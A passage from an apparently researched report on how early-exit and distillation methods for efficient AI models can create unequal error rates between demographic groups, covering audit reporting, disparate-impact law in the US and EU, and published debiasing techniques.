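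Their explanation, based on earlier research, is that the model first processes the context, then forms the idea for the next word, and finally converts that idea into the target language. If the model exits before the last stage, its output could therefore express roughly the right idea, but in English. English speakers might not notice a problem, while Chinese speakers would get English words instead of Chinese ones.

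Zhu and colleagues tested a method that improves answers, rather than saving computation, by contrasting a model's early output with its final one. With Mistral-7B, this raised average accuracy over 11 languages only from 24.5% to 24.9%. When they replaced the early output with one produced by skipping a few lower layers and keeping the top ones, that output was in the right language and accuracy rose to 29.2%. This supports their view that the top layers are needed to convert the output into the right language.

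Training an exit can reduce the problem, since its classifier can learn to produce words in the target language from intermediate features. In Kaplan's experiment, trained exits handled some Chinese tokens early. But auditing an untrained exit in English would reveal little about how it performs in Chinese.

In speech recognition, an untrained shallow exit can produce unusable text for every group. Sayed and colleagues passed the features from each layer to the recognizer's final component, which turns them into text. For all eight groups of speakers, the word error rate was at least 100% at every layer except the last. (The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add words that no one said.) With the full network, one recognizer had an error rate of 2.4% for native Hindi speakers and 18.1% for native Vietnamese speakers. If an audit measured only whether each group got usable text, the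 gap at the earlier layers would be zero because no group did.

This failure may occur only when the final component was trained only on the last layer's output. Sayed and colleagues point out that the earlier layers may still contain the information needed to recognize the words. Kolluri and colleagues partly retrained their shortened recognizer, and it still recognized many words, although it made more errors than the full one and had a wider gap between Black and Asian speakers.

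## Does an exit rule that ignores the input avoid unequal effects or hide them?

An exit rule that ignores the input equalizes exit rates across groups, but not error rates. If a shallow exit is much less accurate for one group, sending everyone to that exit harms that group most, and an audit of exit rates won't reveal this harm. Several rules that seem to ignore the input depend on things that can differ between groups, such as the length of a text or the price of a phone.

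### What independence guarantees

Write K for the exit at which an input stops, and π_k for the share of all inputs that stop at exit k. Suppose K is independent of the input, its label and the person's group, taken together. Then for every group g,

P(K = k | g) = π_k

and the exit-rate gap is zero at every exit.

Now write e_k(g) for the error rate that exit k would have if all of group g's inputs stopped there. Whether exit k gets an input wrong depends only on the input and its label. Since K is independent of both, the inputs that stop at exit k are a random sample of the group's inputs, and the error rate among them is also e_k(g). Averaging over the exits gives

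P(error | g) = Σ_k π_k·e_k(g)

Subtracting group A's error rate from group B's gives the error gap for the whole system:

Σ_k π_k·[e_k(B) − e_k(A)]

When the exit rule ignores the input, the system's gap is the average of the gaps at the individual exits, weighted by how often the network uses each one. It can't be larger than the largest gap at any exit in use. If every input stops at the same exit, the system's gap is the gap at that exit.

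Equal exit rates aren't enough for this result. In the earlier example with misleading inputs, both groups had the same exit rate, but the formula fails because the rule selected inputs by confidence.

The formula also does not limit how large the gap at each exit can be, and gaps at different exits can cancel out. Suppose the network uses two exits equally often. If the error rate is six points higher for group B at one exit and six points higher for group A at the other, the network's overall gap is zero even though both exits are unfair.

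### What a fixed exit can hide

Suppose group B makes up a tenth of a service's users. To save computation, an engineer stops every input at the same intermediate exit.

| | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Average accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 95% | 92% | 94.7% | 3 |
| Fixed exit | 93% | 82% | 91.9% | 11 |

Exit rates and computation per input are identical for the two groups, and average accuracy falls by only 2.8 points, but the accuracy gap between them grows from 3 points to 11. Among 10,000 users, the fixed exit causes 280 more errors, and 100 of these, over a third, affect the 1,000 users in group B.

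The smaller a group is, the less its loss affects average accuracy. If group B were 1% of users, average accuracy would fall by 2.08 points, almost the same as group A's loss of 2 points.

The speech recognizer that Kolluri and colleagues shortened by the same eight layers for everyone is a real example. Other reductions applied to every input can have similar effects. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022), a study of small models that detect spoken keywords on a device, found that choices such as the audio sample rate, a lighter architecture and the amount of pruning could make accuracy differ between male and female speakers.

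The effect of a fixed exit also depends on the kind of text. *SkipDecode* (Del Corro, Del Giorno and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that stopped at the same layer for every token, and scored its output by overlap with a reference text. When the target was to double the speed, the score for describing a restaurant from a list of facts fell from 68.7 to 65.7, while the score for summarizing Reddit posts fell from 26.3 to 17.2. If one group mostly used the model for the first task and another for the second, the same exit would lower the second group's scores far more.

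Some of the shallow exits in the previous section had smaller gaps than the last layer. Using one of them as a fixed exit for every input would narrow the system's gap, though it would often reduce accuracy.

### When a confidence-based rule does better or worse

A confidence-based rule can protect group B if low confidence is a reliable sign that the early answer is wrong. For any rule, the accuracy that a group loses through early exit is

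(share of the group that stops early) × (accuracy that those inputs lose by stopping)

In the example, stopping at the intermediate exit loses 2 points on an average input in group A and 10 in group B. The table compares two confidence-based rules with one that selects inputs at random. To make the comparison fair, all three rules stop 50% of inputs overall at that exit and send the rest to the last layer.

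| Rule | Group A stops early | Group B stops early | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 50% | 50% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 7.0 |
| Confidence, reliable for both groups | 52% | 32% | 94.7% | 91.4% | 3.4 |
| Confidence, misled for group B | 48% | 68% | 94.5% | 82.5% | 12.0 |

In the second row, the inputs that stop early lose only 0.5 points in group A and 2 in group B, because the rule sends most of the difficult ones onward. The exit-rate gap is 20 points, but the error gap is barely larger than at full depth. In the third row, a spurious feature makes the exit confident about exactly the group B inputs it gets wrong, and they lose 14 points by stopping early. That is worse than choosing at random which inputs stop, and even worse than stopping every input early.

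Which row is closer to reality depends on the network. With some backgrounds, the network that Shrestha and colleagues tested was more likely to stop when it was wrong, as in the third row. A fixed or random rule at least doesn't select confident mistakes, so its effect on each group is easy to predict from the accuracy of each exit.

### Rules that only look independent of the input

Engineers also use exit rules based on a token's position, the load on a server or the type of device. These rules don't require the network to assess what a person wrote, but they may still treat people differently, because people differ in how much they write, when they send requests and which phones they own.

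#### Position in the text

Del Corro and colleagues' SkipDecode sets the number of layers by a token's position. Every prompt token goes through the full network. The first token of the answer gets a set maximum number of layers, and the number falls linearly to a minimum at the longest permitted answer. All texts in a batch follow the same schedule, so none has to wait for another text's token that needs more layers. The method runs one layer at the bottom of the network, skips the next ones, and runs the rest of its allotted layers at the top.

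The schedule reflects the fact that later tokens are, on average, easier to predict because the model has more context. But tasks differ in how many layers they need, as the overlap scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter model show.

| Task | Full network | Target of 2× speed | Target of 5× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a restaurant from facts | 67.6 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 27.3 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
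| Summarizing news articles | 29.5 | 28.9 | 18.1 |

At twice the speed, the schedule lowered scores only slightly on every task, and it scored much higher than stopping at one fixed layer. At five times the speed, scores on the restaurant task still barely fell, but the news summaries lost more than a third of their score. Del Corro and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need more layers before the model's internal state settles. They didn't compare results across groups of people.

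Longer answers also get less computation per token. On the restaurant task, the schedule for twice the speed falls from 16 layers to 8 over an answer of up to about 100 tokens. A 40-token answer averages 14.4 layers per token, while an 80-token answer averages 12.8 and its last token gets only 9.6. The longer answer still uses more computation in total. If the same answer takes twice as many tokens in Thai as in English, as mmPISA-bench found for Claude, the Thai speaker waits longer and the end of the answer gets less processing.

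The experiments show a sign of this effect. The restaurant schedule should have averaged 12 layers per token but averaged 14.7, probably because most answers ended well before the limit. The rule ignores content when it sets the number of layers for a token at a given position, but the average over a whole answer still depends on content, because content determines the answer's length.

#### Load on the server

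A service can also stop earlier when many people are using it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, applied this idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At natural breaks in the reasoning, often marked by words such as "Wait", the system has the model produce a trial answer and stops if its confidence passes a threshold:

0.95 − 0.04·tanh((L − 10)/10)

L is a smoothed count of active requests, and the system keeps the threshold between 0.88 and 0.97. The threshold is 0.95 with 10 active requests and about 0.92 with 20. This cut average waiting times by 17 to 38% compared with fixed thresholds and lowered accuracy by one point on average.

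The rule still depends on the input, because it compares the model's confidence with the threshold. It also limits the number of reasoning steps according to prompt length, a rough measure of difficulty. When the server isn't overloaded, a 100-token prompt gets at most 8 steps and a 200-token prompt gets at most 12. Someone who leaves out short words, as in the dialect questions that Koul tested, could therefore get a lower limit for the same question.

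A rule that measures time instead of load still depends on the text. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) describe a system that generates several answers, scores them and returns the best. It generates a second batch only if the best score so far is below a threshold, and the threshold falls if the first batch was slow. Long prompts and answers also take more time, so a person whose language needs more tokens could get fewer attempts even on a quiet server. Jacobson and colleagues know of only one earlier method that responds to load at the time of the request, by Tang and Li's team.

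Even a rule based only on load could affect groups differently if they send requests at different times. Suppose the service in the worked example uses the intermediate exit only during busy hours, when group A sends 40% of its requests and group B sends 70%. Accuracy is then 94.2% for group A and 85.0% for group B, a gap of 9.2 points. If the service instead chose the same overall share of requests at random to exit there, the gap would be 6.4 points. People who work shifts or live in a different time zone from most users might send requests at different times from other users, but each service would need to check its own records.

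*HELIOS* (2025) tracks where recent requests exit and uses this to limit how many of the model's layers it loads. That limit depends largely on the majority's requests and hardly at all on any one person's. A limit that suits 90% of users may be too low for the other 10%.

#### Type of device

Laskaridis and colleagues point out that an exit rule can follow a device's capability, so that weaker phones run fewer layers. Networks can also be nested by width. In *MatFormer* (2023), the smaller model uses only the first neurons of a large component in each layer. Google's Gemma 3n uses this design. Its larger model contains the smaller one, and developers can assemble sizes in between (Google, *Gemma 3n model overview*). The two standard sizes need as little as 2 and 3 gigabytes of memory (Google, *Introducing Gemma 3n*). An app could therefore give people with cheaper phones a smaller model.

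The smaller versions are usually less accurate. *FjORD* (2021), which trains submodels of several sizes across many devices, reports that the larger submodels did better.

Phones also reflect income to some extent. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study by Bertrand and Kamenica in which owning an iPhone in 2016 predicted high income in the United States 69% of the time. No other brand was as good a predictor in any year they examined.

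A more recent measurement found a much weaker link. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, studied 53,253 phones in a European capital. They sorted the phone models into three tiers by age, price and speed. High-tier phones typically cost about six times as much as low-tier phones and scored four times as high on a speed test. The researchers estimated each owner's neighborhood from the phone's location at night. Low-tier phones were only slightly more common in deprived areas. For any cutoff on the deprivation index, the share of each tier's phones in areas below it differed between tiers by at most about five percentage points.

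Neighborhoods contain people with very different incomes, so this may understate the link for individuals. Differences between regions may also be larger than differences within a city. Low-tier phones made up 22% of the sample in the capital but 41% in the same operator's records for the whole country. (The national records date from 2022, and Zanella and colleagues sorted those phones separately, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

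Small differences in phone ownership would add little to the gap in the worked example. Suppose low-tier phones get the intermediate exit, and 25% of group A and 30% of group B own such phones. The error gap is then 5.5 points, compared with 3 at full depth. If 25% of both groups owned them, the gap would still be 5 points. Most of the increase comes from the exit's lower accuracy for group B and would remain even if phone tier were unrelated to income.

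#### Which rules ignore the person

| What sets the depth | What can still differ between groups |
|---|---|
| One exit for every input | Accuracy at that exit |
| A random draw | Accuracy at each exit |
| Token position | Length of the answer, and the tasks people use the model for |
| Server load alone | Time of the request |
| Server load with confidence and prompt length | Time, wording and length |
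| Time taken so far | Load, and length of the prompt and answer |
| Recent requests from all users | How closely a group resembles the majority |
| Type of device | Income and region |

Only the first two rules meet the proof's conditions, and only if they apply to everyone who uses the service. Even these rules equalize computation per input rather than per person, because some people send longer texts or need to ask again after a wrong answer.

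### Removing a model's reasoning from every question

A rule can also limit how much a model writes before it answers. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, tested the extreme case, in which the model answers every question without reasoning first. Every token still passes through all the layers, so this isn't early exit in the usual sense, but the rule is the same for every input.

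They gave the BBQ questions to two of the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The right answer to the ambiguous questions is always "unknown". The bias score here is the absolute difference between the numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, as a percentage of all ambiguous questions. The table shows averages over nine categories.

| Model, ambiguous questions | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Bias with reasoning | Bias without |
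|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 84.3% | 26.1% | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 78.9% | 63.6% | 7.9 | 9.2 |

Without reasoning, the Qwen model was right less often than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers. It named a group in about 74% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% with reasoning. Its bias score doubled, but the number of stereotyped answers grew more. If the lean in every category was toward the stereotype, these answers rose from about 11% to 44% of questions. The score grew less because counter-stereotyped answers also became more common and offset part of the increase.

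The same change affected the categories very differently, so a rule that treats every question identically can still have unequal effects on the groups in the questions. For the Qwen model, the bias score rose from 16.0 to 34.1 for physical appearance and from 7.2 to 21.5 for socioeconomic status. It stayed at 1.6 for sexual orientation and fell from 5.8 to 3.0 for religion. Accuracy fell sharply in all four categories, so the lower score for religion isn't evidence of a better model.

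The way Luo and colleagues removed the reasoning may explain part of the damage. They filled in the reasoning section with the words "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and had the model continue from there, without training it to answer directly. Both models had learned to answer after a long chain of reasoning, so this put them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to give short answers might do much better. Llama's drop was much smaller than Qwen's on ambiguous questions, but when the questions included the missing facts, accuracy fell by 27.6 points for Llama and 11.6 for Qwen. This suggests that the size of the effect depends on both the model and the type of question.

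The result also doesn't show that less reasoning always means more bias. In the Llama model, accuracy on ambiguous questions was fairly stable when the reasoning contained up to two words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and fell sharply when it contained three or more. Stopping at an intermediate point might therefore prevent some stereotyped answers. But harder questions could be causing both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, and Luo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and correctness. Testing the same questions with several fixed reasoning limits would help separate these explanations.

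### What an audit has to report

An audit of an exit rule that ignores the input needs error rates by group at each exit, because the exit rates don't measure harm. The auditor can get these error rates by running every input through every exit, as Koul ran every question through every model. An audit of a confidence-based rule also needs the error rates among the inputs that stop at each exit.

Because the same inputs go through the early exit and the last one, the auditor can count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the worked example, stopping early causes a net loss of 20 correct answers per 1,000 people in group A and 100 per 1,000 in group B. These counts separate the effect of the exit from the gap that already exists at full depth.

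The audit has to test the deployed version of the model, because developers may have reduced the precision of its weights, pruned it or cut it to a different depth for each type of phone since the last evaluation. If the exit schedule is based on position, the audit should also separate short answers from long ones. If the exit rule depends on load, the audit should cover both busy and quiet periods.

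#### Enough people in each group

With 25 people from group B, an accuracy of 82% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so an audit could easily miss the 11-point gap. The margin is 7.5 points with 100 people and 2.4 with 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 100 from group B, and a third of them might stop at a given exit under a confidence-based rule. Auditors therefore need to recruit extra people from small groups, then weight the results when calculating an overall average.

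In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) excluded groups with fewer than 25 test cases. This avoids the most unreliable figures but can remove a badly served group from the report. An audit should state its minimum group size and list the groups it leaves out.

Tomar proposes nine items that every audit should disclose, based on tests with US census data. One is how much the results change when the auditor repeats the audit. In the tests, an automatic procedure chose among five ways of training or adjusting a model, some of them designed to reduce unfairness. Hiding some or all of the protected attributes changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with complete data but a different random seed and different samples of the data changed it in 53.8%, so the second figure reflects more than randomness in the software. Still,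 without such a baseline, a reader might blame missing data for changes that would have happened anyway.

The worst-served group can also change from one run to the next. In 73.4% of the cases where one fairness method seemed to have harmed people in some combination of race and sex, the worst-served combination differed from the original model's. Between two runs of the original model, it differed 58.4% of the time. Reporting only the worst group's accuracy would not show these changes, so Tomar recommends naming the group and stating how often it changes.

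Reports should give accuracy alongside every gap. The same fairness method lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points and the worst-served group's accuracy by the same amount. A smaller gap can therefore mean that results have become worse for everyone, as with the weak shallow exits in the previous section.

#### When demographic data is missing

Many companies don't know their users' race or disability status, and some people decline to provide it. An audit can still report how many records lack the information and how accurate the system is for those people. It can also calculate the range in which a group's true accuracy must lie. Suppose the system is right for 450 of 500 people known to belong to group B, and for 60 of 100 people whose group is unknown. If only the 40 of those 100 who got wrong answers belong to group B, the system's accuracy for the group is 83%. If only the 60 who got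 right answers do, it is 91%.

When the range is too wide, a company could ask a sample of users to volunteer the information or test the model on a dataset that already includes it, such as Fair-Speech. In Tomar's experiments, the training methods had no access to the protected attributes, but the evaluation used them, so the experiments don't show that an audit can do without such data.

A legally required audit may not cover errors. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools requires companies to publish selection rates relative to the most-selected group, by sex, race and their combinations. Companies must also state how many people have no recorded category, but Tomar notes that they may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. A fixed exit could double a group's error rate without changing how often the tool selects its members, so the published rates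 might not show the increase.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as deliberately using a shallower exit for one race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Using the same fixed exit for everyone wouldn't normally be disparate treatment, but it could have a disparate impact.

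The harm alone doesn't make a practice unlawful. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Disparate impact liability is top of mind*, a lending practice with a disparate impact is lawful only if it is necessary for a legitimate business interest and no less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender could argue that a fixed exit saves money. A rejected applicant could reply that another rule, such as the reliable confidence-based one in the example, would save nearly as much with a smaller gap between groups. Both arguments require error rates by group from an audit.

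The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing this principle. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* describes Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025 and which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department then removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department has also issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyzes.

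For lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule in April 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Two organizations sued over the changes on October 29, so the courts may still reverse them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

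Employment law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, as Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains. An executive order can't repeal a statute. In September 2025, the federal employment commission told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate impact liability* (2025), but workers can still bring their own cases. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now argues that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, though the department's opinion is not a court ruling.

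State and local laws also apply. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Unequal results can still help prove intent (National Law Review, *Justice Department erases disparate impact liability Title VI enforcement*). If a company learned from an audit that its fixed exit harmed one group and kept the exit because of that harm, the audit could become evidence of disparate treatment.

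The European Union makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under its Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A second directive from the same year applies this test to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. Neither directive requires intent, so an employer whose hiring tool used a fixed exit could be liable if the tool put one of these groups at a particular disadvantage and the saving in computation didn't justify the disadvantage.

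## What reduces inherited bias and unequal exits?

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce the bias that a student model inherits, mostly by changing what it learns from the teacher. Much less evidence exists on how to reduce unequal exits.

### Changing what the teacher passes on

Some methods, such as AdaAlpha and Residual-as-Teacher, limit the teacher's influence where the teacher is unreliable. BAT-KD (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) raises the temperature for hate-speech examples that a detector marks as biased. Other methods change the information the teacher provides.

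#### Fair feature distillation

A teacher that judges attractiveness partly by skin color may also have learned something useful about the shape of faces. Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021), tried to pass on only the features that don't separate groups. Such features are hard to identify directly. The researchers therefore combined the teacher's features for each answer across all groups, expecting most group-specific features to wash out. The student minimizes

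CE + (λ/2)·Σ_y Σ_a D²(teacher's features for answer y, student's features for answer y in group a)

D is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they match. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because every group has the same target, the penalty also pulls the groups toward each other. Suppose the student has a single feature, which is 0.8 for reliable borrowers in group A and 0.2 for those in group B, and the teacher's combined value is 0.5. The squared distances sum to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which is half of 0.36, the squared distance between the groups. Jung and colleagues proved that, with two groups, the sum is never less than half the squared distance between them. The sum therefore reaches zero only if the student represents both groups in the same way, which also satisfies equalized odds.

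MFD was tested on three tasks. The first was recognizing objects in a dataset where some classes were mostly in color and others mostly in gray, with color and gray images as the two groups. The second was judging age, with ethnic groups compared, and the third was judging attractiveness, with men and women compared. The gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups on any class, in percentage points.

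| Training | Objects: accuracy | Gap | Age: accuracy | Gap | Attractiveness: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.6% | 31.3 | 74.5% | 39.3 | 78.3% | 21.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.3% | 34.1 | 76.2% | 41.3 | 78.6% | 22.5 |
| Balanced sampling, no teacher | 82.7% | 7.1 | 75.2% | 38.5 | 79.7% | 5.2 |
| Similar penalty, no teacher | 82.5% | 6.2 | 72.4% | 35.0 | 79.8% | 3.0 |
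| MFD | 82.8% | 6.1 | 74.7% | 28.5 | 80.2% | 5.9 |

Ordinary distillation widened the gap on every task, and MFD narrowed it. However, MFD also trains on equal numbers of examples from each group and class. On two of the tasks, balanced sampling without a teacher produced most of the improvement. The teacher mattered most for age, where the gap was 28.5 points with it and 35.0 without.

In another test, more relevant to inherited bias, Jung and colleagues trained object-recognition teachers on increasingly skewed data but kept the student's data the same. The teachers became less fair, while the gaps in students trained with MFD hardly changed. MFD can therefore keep a teacher's bias from reaching the student, at least on this artificial task, but it requires a group label for every training image. The teacher and student also had the same architecture in these tests, so the results don't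 show how well a much smaller student would do.

#### Swapping gendered words

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) changed the teacher's probabilities before a student language model learned from them. A program swaps the gendered words in a sentence, turning "She works as a" into "He works as a". The teacher predicts the next word for both sentences, and the student learns from a combination of the two predictions. If the teacher gives "nurse" 8% and "engineer" 2% after "She works as a", and the reverse after "He works as a", averaging gives both words 5% in both sentences. Another version of the method takes the larger probability for each word and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

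The researchers distilled the 12-layer GPT-2 into a six-layer student, which then continued sentences about professions. For each type of profession, they counted the texts that leaned male and those that leaned female, then divided the smaller count by the larger, so a ratio of 1 means equal numbers. The average ratio was 0.56 for the teacher and 0.49 for an ordinary student. Taking the larger probability raised the student's ratio to 0.57. Adding swapped sentences to the training text, without changing the teacher's probabilities, raised it to 0.75, and making both changes raised it to 0.90. The student became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

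Most of the improvement thus came from the added text, which doesn't need a teacher. Fine-tuning a finished student on original and swapped sentences gave a ratio of 0.87. Developers who distill from a teacher's text alone can't change the teacher's probabilities, but they can still add swapped sentences.

The improvement didn't carry over to other tasks. When the models identified professions from biographies, the true positive rates for men and women still differed by about 10 points. Deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced the difference to 6.6 points with the same accuracy. The method needs a list of paired words instead of group labels, but 22 of 500 swapped texts were incorrect in a manual check. Preliminary tests on race showed a smaller improvement than those on gender. GPT-2 is also much smaller than current language models.

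#### A teacher for each group

Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, used several deliberately specialized teachers. Their method for medical images, FairDi, first trains one network on all patients with an existing fairness method, then freezes everything except the last layer. It trains a separate last layer for each group, and these are the teachers. Finally, it trains one new last layer, the student, with the loss

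0.95·T²·KL(student, teacher for the patient's group) + 0.05·weighted label loss

The temperature T is 1.5, and the label loss gives extra weight to difficult examples and poorly served groups. Once trained, the student doesn't need a patient's group as an input.

Across 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the average difference in AUC between groups was 0.059 with ordinary training and 0.017 with FairDi. The average AUC for the worst-served group rose from 0.808 to 0.905. The existing fairness method alone reduced the difference to 0.025 and raised the worst-served group's AUC to 0.882, so distillation accounts for only part of the improvement.

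On one set of eye images, distillation slightly widened the gap in AUC between men and women, from 0.029 to 0.035. But AUC rose for both groups, from 0.919 to 0.986 for men and from 0.947 to 0.951 for women.

FairDi took about 40 minutes to train on one dataset, compared with 20 for ordinary training, and it needs a group label for every training image. The results show that a student can combine what specialized teachers have learned, but because FairDi's student is as large as its teachers, they don't show that a compressed model would stay fair.

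### Using an early exit to find neglected examples

DeDiER, the method that Tiwari and colleagues developed, combines distillation with an early exit. It makes use of their finding that early layers tend to make confident mistakes on examples that break the usual pattern. After each pass through the training data, a small classifier on one of the student's early layers learns to predict the labels. If it gets an example right, that example has a weight of 1 in the distillation loss. If it gets the example wrong, the weight is

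exp(β·margin^α)

where the margin is the difference between its two highest probabilities. The student then learns more from the teacher on the examples with high weights.

The best settings for the bird photographs described earlier were α = 0.05 and β = 4. These give a mistake a weight of 53 when its margin is 0.9, 35 when it is 0.1, and 24 even when it is 0.01, so the weight depends much more on whether the early classifier is wrong than on how confident it is. Photographs with mismatched backgrounds had average weights of 39 and 49, depending on the type of bird, compared with 3 and 11 for the others. Based on these averages, the mismatched photographs make up 5% of the training images but receive about 31% of the total weight.

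The table compares DeDiER with ordinary distillation from the same teachers, using only the teacher term of the loss.

| Task | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DeDiER | Average, ordinary | Average, DeDiER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 84.9% | 89.8% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Blond hair | 84.4% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Toxic comments | 74.0% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 51.0% | 78.9% | 57.3% | 80.1% |

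DeDiER improved worst-group accuracy on all four tasks. *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2024) reports that overall accuracy improved on three of them, but it improved on only two compared with the ordinary distillation in this table. The large improvement on sentence pairs may be partly due to a poorly trained comparison model, since its 57.3% accuracy is very low for this task. DeDiER's advantage in worst-group accuracy over the most similar earlier method was smaller, at 0.1 to 3.3 points.

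DeDiER trains the student without group labels, but Sagawa and colleagues' method, which produced the teachers, needs them, and the researchers chose the settings using validation data with group labels. The approach also depended on the teacher being fair. An ordinary student that learned only from the teacher reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy on birds, but one that learned equally from the teacher and the class labels reached 67.9%. The class labels were correct, but learning from them on photographs where most birds matched their backgrounds encouraged the student to rely on the background. It may therefore help to give a fair teacher more weight, whereas AdaAlpha reduces the weight of an unreliable one.

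#### What the early confidence means for exits

Fasth and Singh (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*, write that early layers are more confident on the worst group than on the dataset on average. The original measurement, described earlier, is narrower because it compares only mistakes on the worst group with mistakes on other groups.

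DeDiER may make a model less likely to exit early on these mistakes. During training, the early classifier still got many of the mismatched birds wrong but became less confident in those wrong answers. A confidence-based rule would then send more of these images to later layers. However, Tiwari and colleagues used the early classifier only to set training weights, so they didn't measure the effect of stopping the student there.

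#### A variant without a fairness result

Fasth and Singh replaced DeDiER's margin with an uncertainty estimate based on the work of Meronen and colleagues. The estimate uses a Laplace approximation, which averages predictions over a range of plausible values for the classifier's last-layer weights instead of using one fixed set. Each example is then weighted by exp(β·H^α), where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

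The new entropy formula gives uncertain examples more weight than confident mistakes, although confident mistakes were DeDiER's main way of identifying the worst group. Suppose the early classifier gives a wrong answer a probability of 98% and the other two answers 1% each. With DeDiER's settings for sentence pairs, α = 0.2 and β = 3, the margin formula gives this mistake a weight of about 20, and the entropy formula gives it 7. If the classifier instead splits its probability evenly among the three answers, the margin formula gives a weight of 1 and the entropy formula gives 21.

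On sentence pairs, the student's average accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 84.5% for its teacher. The paper's tables don't include worst-group accuracy, so they don't show that the variant made the student fairer.

### Does a debiased teacher produce a debiased student?

With DeDiER, the student's worst-group accuracy on birds came within two percentage points of its teacher's 91.4%. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* tested eight debiasing methods and five model sizes. Its conference abstract emphasizes that the benefits of debiasing transferred well between models of similar size, while the later version concludes that distillation undermines debiasing overall.

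Using a larger teacher didn't solve the problem and could make it worse. In ordinary training without a debiasing method, replacing the smallest student's medium-sized teacher with the next larger one widened the gap between its scores on ordinary and hard tests from 6.5 to 8.1 points. The researchers suggest that a small student can't learn everything a large teacher has learned, and that debiasing and imitating the teacher can be hard to optimize together. Two of the methods were especially sensitive to the model's size and the random seed.

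They recommend three remedies:

- **Better data.** For images, the teacher and student train on data with equal numbers from each group. For text, they train on generated examples that a filter has selected to remove shortcuts.
- **Smaller steps.** The teacher trains a slightly smaller student, which then trains a still smaller one.
- **A head start.** The student begins with weights copied from the teacher's first layers.

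The table shows how far the students' accuracy fell below their teachers', in percentage points.

| Method | Ordinary tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Smaller steps | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

The study also reports that better data reduced the difference between teachers' and students' reliance on shortcuts from 12.7 to 8.2 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, where teachers are ahead by 5.1 points on ordinary tests and 7.3 on hard ones, so the average difference in reliance should be 2.2. The hard-test results are easier to interpret.

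Better data helped most, but distillation still gave no benefit on average when the goal was to avoid shortcuts. On hard tests, undistilled models were 0.7 points more accurate than distilled ones before the data was improved and 0.2 points more accurate afterward. For images, balancing the data also requires group labels.

Smaller steps have succeeded, but Lukasik and colleagues found that repeated distillation reduced accuracy on the worst classes to zero. Their experiment used very unbalanced data and an ordinary teacher, whose mistakes could build up from one round to the next. Smaller steps may help when the main problem is the difference in size between teacher and student, but they may harm rare classes when the main problem is the teacher's mistakes.

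Developers need to test each protected attribute separately, whatever remedy they use, because in Dey and Kumar's experiment distillation narrowed the gap by sex but widened it by race.

### Remedies for unequal exits

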